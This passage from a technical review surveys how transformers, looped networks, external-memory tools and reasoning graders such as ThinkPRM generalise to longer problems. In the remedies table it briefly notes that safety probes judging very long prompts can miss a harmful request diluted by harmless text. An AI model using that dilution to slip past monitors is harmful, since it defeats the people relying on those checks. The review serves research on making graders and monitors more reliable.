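When each swap was written as a single token, removing the position encoding raised accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 18.0% to 90.6%, so absolute positions were part of the problem. When the swaps were written as sentences, the network couldn't learn even the training lengths without the encoding, presumably because it needed positions to identify which words belonged to the same swap. Graders read sentences, so removing the encoding is unlikely to work for them.

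Jung and colleagues also tried position numbers that repeat after a fixed number of swaps. These gave the best average results in networks that repeated a deeper block of layers.

The position encoding that scores best at the training length may not hold up best on longer strings. Liu and colleagues found that sinusoidal encodings, a standard way to represent positions as waves of different frequencies, could match or beat a simple linear encoding on 40-symbol strings but lose more accuracy on 80-symbol strings.

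### Repeating the same layers

Looped transformers, also called recurrent transformers, apply the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds sequential computation without writing out intermediate steps. Because every repetition uses the same weights, the design also encourages the network to learn one reusable step.

Jung and colleagues compared their looped network with an ordinary seven-layer transformer that used about as much computation on the training lengths. Both solved every problem of 2 to 10 swaps. On 11 to 19 swaps, the looped network scored 90.6% and the ordinary one 28.1%.

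A larger looped network, with four layers in the repeated block, scored 99.4% on 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% on 20 to 40. An ordinary 12-layer network of the same width scored 38.1% and 0% on the same two ranges. On 40 to 80 swaps, even the strongest looped networks were close to chance. Repeating the block more times at test time extended the range somewhat but did not prevent the eventual failure.

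The fixed number of layers was therefore only one cause of the ordinary network's failure. Jung and colleagues trained only on the final arrangement, which doesn't specify what each repetition of the block should do. A network can repeat its block ten times for ten swaps without carrying out one swap each time.

Wang and colleagues' method, progress-aligned recurrence (PAR), does specify this. They divided the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B into three groups of eight. The network runs the first group once to produce features e of the input, runs the middle group C repeatedly, and uses the last group to read out an answer. Repetition k computes

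sₖ = C(W[e; sₖ₋₁]),

where sₖ is the internal state and W is a learned layer that combines the input features with the previous state. PAR adds two requirements:

- The answer read out after repetition k must match the arrangement after the first k moves.
- After each repetition, the network rescales its internal state to the size it had after the first one, so that it can't steadily grow or shrink.

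To see which requirement mattered, Wang and colleagues trained variants on up to 16 moves and tested them on 256. Here the network only had to name the object in one of five boxes, so random guessing would score 20%.

| Training target | Rescaling | Accuracy at 256 moves, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer after every repetition | Yes | 21%, 21% |
| Final answer after the last repetition | No | 15% |
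| Final answer after the last repetition | Yes | 26%, 19%, 36% |
| Arrangement after each move | No | 20% |
| Arrangement after each move | Yes | 100%, 100%, 99% |

Neither change did much alone, so anyone who tried only one would probably have dismissed it. Some variants had only one run, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

On the harder version, which requires all five objects to be right, PAR trained on up to 32 moves averaged 99.5% at 256 moves and 95.5% at 512. The standard deviation at 512 was 11 points, which one run at about 73% and five near 100% would produce.

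In one experiment, Wang and colleagues first trained an ordinary network to solve problems of up to 16 moves in a single pass, then used its weights as the starting point for PAR. This network's accuracy fell halfway to chance at about 1.4 times the training length, while both networks that started from the original language model stayed accurate up to 256 moves. The researchers conclude that the first network kept its one-pass solution and never learned the repeated step. If this holds more widely, giving a grader a better training target may not remove a working shortcut it has already learned.

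#### Positions and stopping

Wang and colleagues also tried a method related to randomized positions, in which they multiplied position numbers by a random factor of up to 8 during a short extra round of training. This did not help an ordinary transformer trained on up to 16 moves, whose accuracy was at chance by 48 moves. It did help a version of PAR that learns without labels for the intermediate arrangements, using its own answers to shorter problems as targets. Before the extra training, that version's accuracy collapsed at 512 moves, and afterwards it reached up to 99.7%. Unfamiliar positions had been limiting its accuracy, but the extra training could help only a network that had already learned the step.

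A looped network also needs a way to stop after the right number of repetitions. PAR's answer was right at the correct repetition but deteriorated within a few more. Wang and colleagues trained the network to signal when it had finished, and it scored 92.9% at 512 moves, compared with 93.2% when they supplied the number of moves. Training it instead to hold the finished answer through extra repetitions gave accuracy below 1% at the same length.

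#### Where the method stops working

PAR needs a task with a natural sequence of intermediate states. Graph reachability, the task of deciding whether a path connects two points, has no single natural sequence because many paths can be explored at once. Wang and colleagues trained on paths of up to five links, and with every method they tried, accuracy fell halfway to chance before paths reached 3.5 times that length.

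Results also varied much more in larger models. With 7 billion parameters, the best of three runs was perfect at 256 moves, but the average was 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8%. When the swaps appeared as ordinary sentences, a variant of PAR trained on up to 16 swaps scored 94% to 96% at 32 swaps and 79% at 64. That is well above the 17% expected from guessing, but accuracy held up only to a much shorter length than on the symbolic task.

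### Longer reasoning during training

Labels for intermediate steps are often unavailable. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* whether the amount of reasoning during training affects which rule a network learns when it is rewarded only for the final answer. They started with an example where the training data leave out one point.

Suppose five points, numbered 0 to 4, form a ring, and the rule is to move one place forward. The training data gives the correct answers for 0, 1, 2 and 3 but omits 4. A learner that can choose any table of answers can fit this data perfectly and still send 4 anywhere.

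Now suppose its answers must come from applying one table six times in a row. The learner may choose any table for the single step, but most of the wrong overall answers become impossible:

- **4 goes to 2, 3 or 4.** With only five points, any path enters a loop within four moves, so after six applications every answer must lie on a loop. If 4 goes to 2, the loop contains only 2, 3 and 4. But the training data send 0 to 1, so 1 is an answer that isn't on a loop. The same argument rules out 3 and 4.
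- **4 goes to 1.** The points 1 to 4 would then form a loop of four. The single-step table would also have to go round those four points, but six moves round a loop of four amount to two, which reach only every other point. They can't produce one loop through all four.
- **4 goes to 0.** This is the correct answer, and it is possible. Six single moves round a ring of five go round once and end one place forward.

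Requiring the learner to repeat a step therefore leaves only the correct answer for a point it never saw. But more repetitions are not always better. With seven, sending 4 to 1 becomes possible again. With ten, the learner can't express the correct rule at all, because if a table cycles through all five points, applying it ten times returns every point to where it started.

Xue and colleagues prove that, for a ring of n points and k > n − 1 repetitions, the correct rule is the only perfect fit if k shares a factor greater than 1 with n − 1 but not with n. For five points, 40% of large k meet this condition. For 2,311 points, at least 75% do, and choosing n suitably can bring the share as close to 100% as desired. The example is artificial, but it shows how repetition can rule out wrong rules that the training data can't.

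They found a similar effect in trained networks. In one task, a looped transformer had to make four jumps through a sequence, each time finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the position just after it. The training problems were all ones in which the positions visited had an even sum. On new problems of this kind, accuracy was nearly 100% with about two loops. On problems with an odd sum, accuracy kept improving up to about 44 loops, so a developer who chose the number of loops by ordinary validation would have chosen far too few.

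Xue and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to find roots of polynomials, each with a different limit on how many tokens it could write. Accuracy on polynomials was highest with a limit of 256 tokens, but accuracy on mixed arithmetic, which wasn't part of this training, kept rising with larger limits. The pattern remained when every model could write 4,096 tokens at test time, so it came from the limit used in training.

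With limits of 128 and 256 tokens, rewards began to rise just as the responses suddenly became shorter, and the models ended up giving answers with little working. A larger limit may therefore help partly because it avoids teaching the model to skip steps that it needs elsewhere.

One experiment changes how the problems are built and the other changes the topic, but neither tests longer problems. Xue and colleagues also caution that some shortcuts may persist through any amount of repetition, in which case more reasoning during training wouldn't help.

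### External memory

State-space models, such as Mamba, read their input in order and keep a memory of fixed size, so they have only finitely many internal states from which to produce an answer. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Infinity and Beyond* that such a model must eventually fail on tasks where the number of likely answers grows without limit, even if it writes a chain of thought or makes one tool call.

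Letting a model use an external memory repeatedly removes this limit. Malach and colleagues gave models a tool that places pointers in the text, moves them one symbol at a time and reads the symbols they point to. They trained Mamba on detailed records of long addition with numbers of up to five digits, and it then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Without the tool, or with only a single tool call, models extrapolated little or not at all.

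The tool isn't enough by itself, since a transformer trained on the same records failed on longer sums. The method also depends on training records that spell out a suitable algorithm. The method did less well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of disks. After training on up to 8 disks, the best of ten Mamba runs solved 49% of 12-disk puzzles.

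### Graders that write out a check

A grader that writes out its reasoning can use many forward passes on each step, so it can check the steps in order, restating each one, redoing the calculation and recording a verdict before moving on. Restating a step also puts its content near the text the grader is writing, so the next few passes don't have to retrieve it from far back. If the solution skips a calculation, the grader can do it.

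Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained graders called ThinkPRM that write out their reasoning as they check a solution. They had a reasoning model write checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label. They then fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these checks, which contain about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they used all 712,000 labels in the dataset to train graders that only output scores.

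ThinkPRM outscored these graders by up to 8 F1 points on Zheng and colleagues' collection of mathematics solutions. Prompting it to check its work again increased the lead to 15 points on a sample of 200 Omni-MATH solutions. It was also better at choosing among answers to physics questions and programming problems, although it was fine-tuned only on mathematics.

Khalifa and colleagues sort some of their results by difficulty, where the gains came mainly on harder problems, but they don't sort them by solution length. The closest evidence on length comes from agents' records, where Gemini 3 Flash was more stable with extended reasoning than without it. Khalifa and colleagues' filter required every step's verdict to match and discarded checks of more than 4,096 tokens, so it may have removed long solutions from the training data, as Lee and colleagues' filter did.

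#### Unfinished and unusable checks

A written check gets longer as the solution does, so it can reach the token limit before it is complete. The training checks averaged 1,037 tokens for solutions that averaged 9.5 steps, or about 109 tokens per step. At that rate, the 8,192 tokens that Khalifa and colleagues allowed would cover about 75 steps. To score a solution, they then append the question "Is the solution correct?" and read the probability of "yes", whether or not the check is complete. The grader could therefore miss an error at step 90 even if it correctly judged every step it reached.

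Models that hadn't been fine-tuned for checking often failed in other ways. Some tried to solve the problem from scratch and never judged the solution. Others gave a verdict in the wrong format, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. For one 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones were most often between 7,000 and 8,000. Changing a few words of the instructions could change F1 by 3 or 4 points.

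Fine-tuning shortened the checks. It also reduced the number of checks without a usable verdict in every model except the largest, where that number rose slightly. The smallest model gained more than 70 points of F1, so it must have started below 30, which is lower than random verdicts would have scored (39.1 on OlympiadBench and 32.7 on Omni-MATH). Much of its improvement probably came from giving usable verdicts more often rather than from judging the reasoning better.

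An unfinished check gives no verdict, so the developer has to decide how to count it. Counting unfinished checks as rejections will make false rejections rise with length, while counting them as acceptances will let long faulty solutions pass.

A check that finishes can still go wrong because each verdict becomes part of the grader's input for later steps. Khalifa and colleagues found that after ThinkPRM marked one step as incorrect, it was more likely to mark later steps as incorrect too. It could therefore wrongly reject solutions that make an error and then correct it. This effect resembles the history entanglement that Phua and colleagues found in search.

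### Remedies tested on solvers and on judges

Most of these remedies were tested on networks that compute an answer. Three, including Phua and colleagues' attention mask and the redesigned Gemini probes, were tested on networks that judge an input.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What the tested networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Written states with a recency bias | A count replaces the tracking of a state | Computed states |
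| Changed position encodings | Unfamiliar positions | Computed states and sums |
| Repeated layers with a target for each step | Too few layers, and no defined step | Computed states |
| Longer reasoning during training | Wrong rules that fit the training data | Computed answers |
| Repeated use of an external memory | Fixed-size memory | Computed answers |
| A mask that hides earlier steps | Irrelevant history affects the verdict | Judged whether to backtrack in small searches |
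| A maximum or short windows in place of an average | Harmless text dilutes a harmful request | Judged prompts of up to about a million tokens |
| A written check before the verdict | Too little sequential computation | Judged solutions of varying difficulty |

Building the mask and the redesigned probes required knowing which part of the input should determine the verdict. A written check doesn't require this knowledge, but there is less evidence that it helps on longer work.

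A network that computes the right answer at any length could in principle check a claimed answer by comparing the two, but recurrent networks' trouble with checking positions in Butoi and colleagues' ring task suggests that the ability may not carry over. A developer who borrows a remedy from networks that compute answers would therefore still have to test it on a checker at greater lengths.
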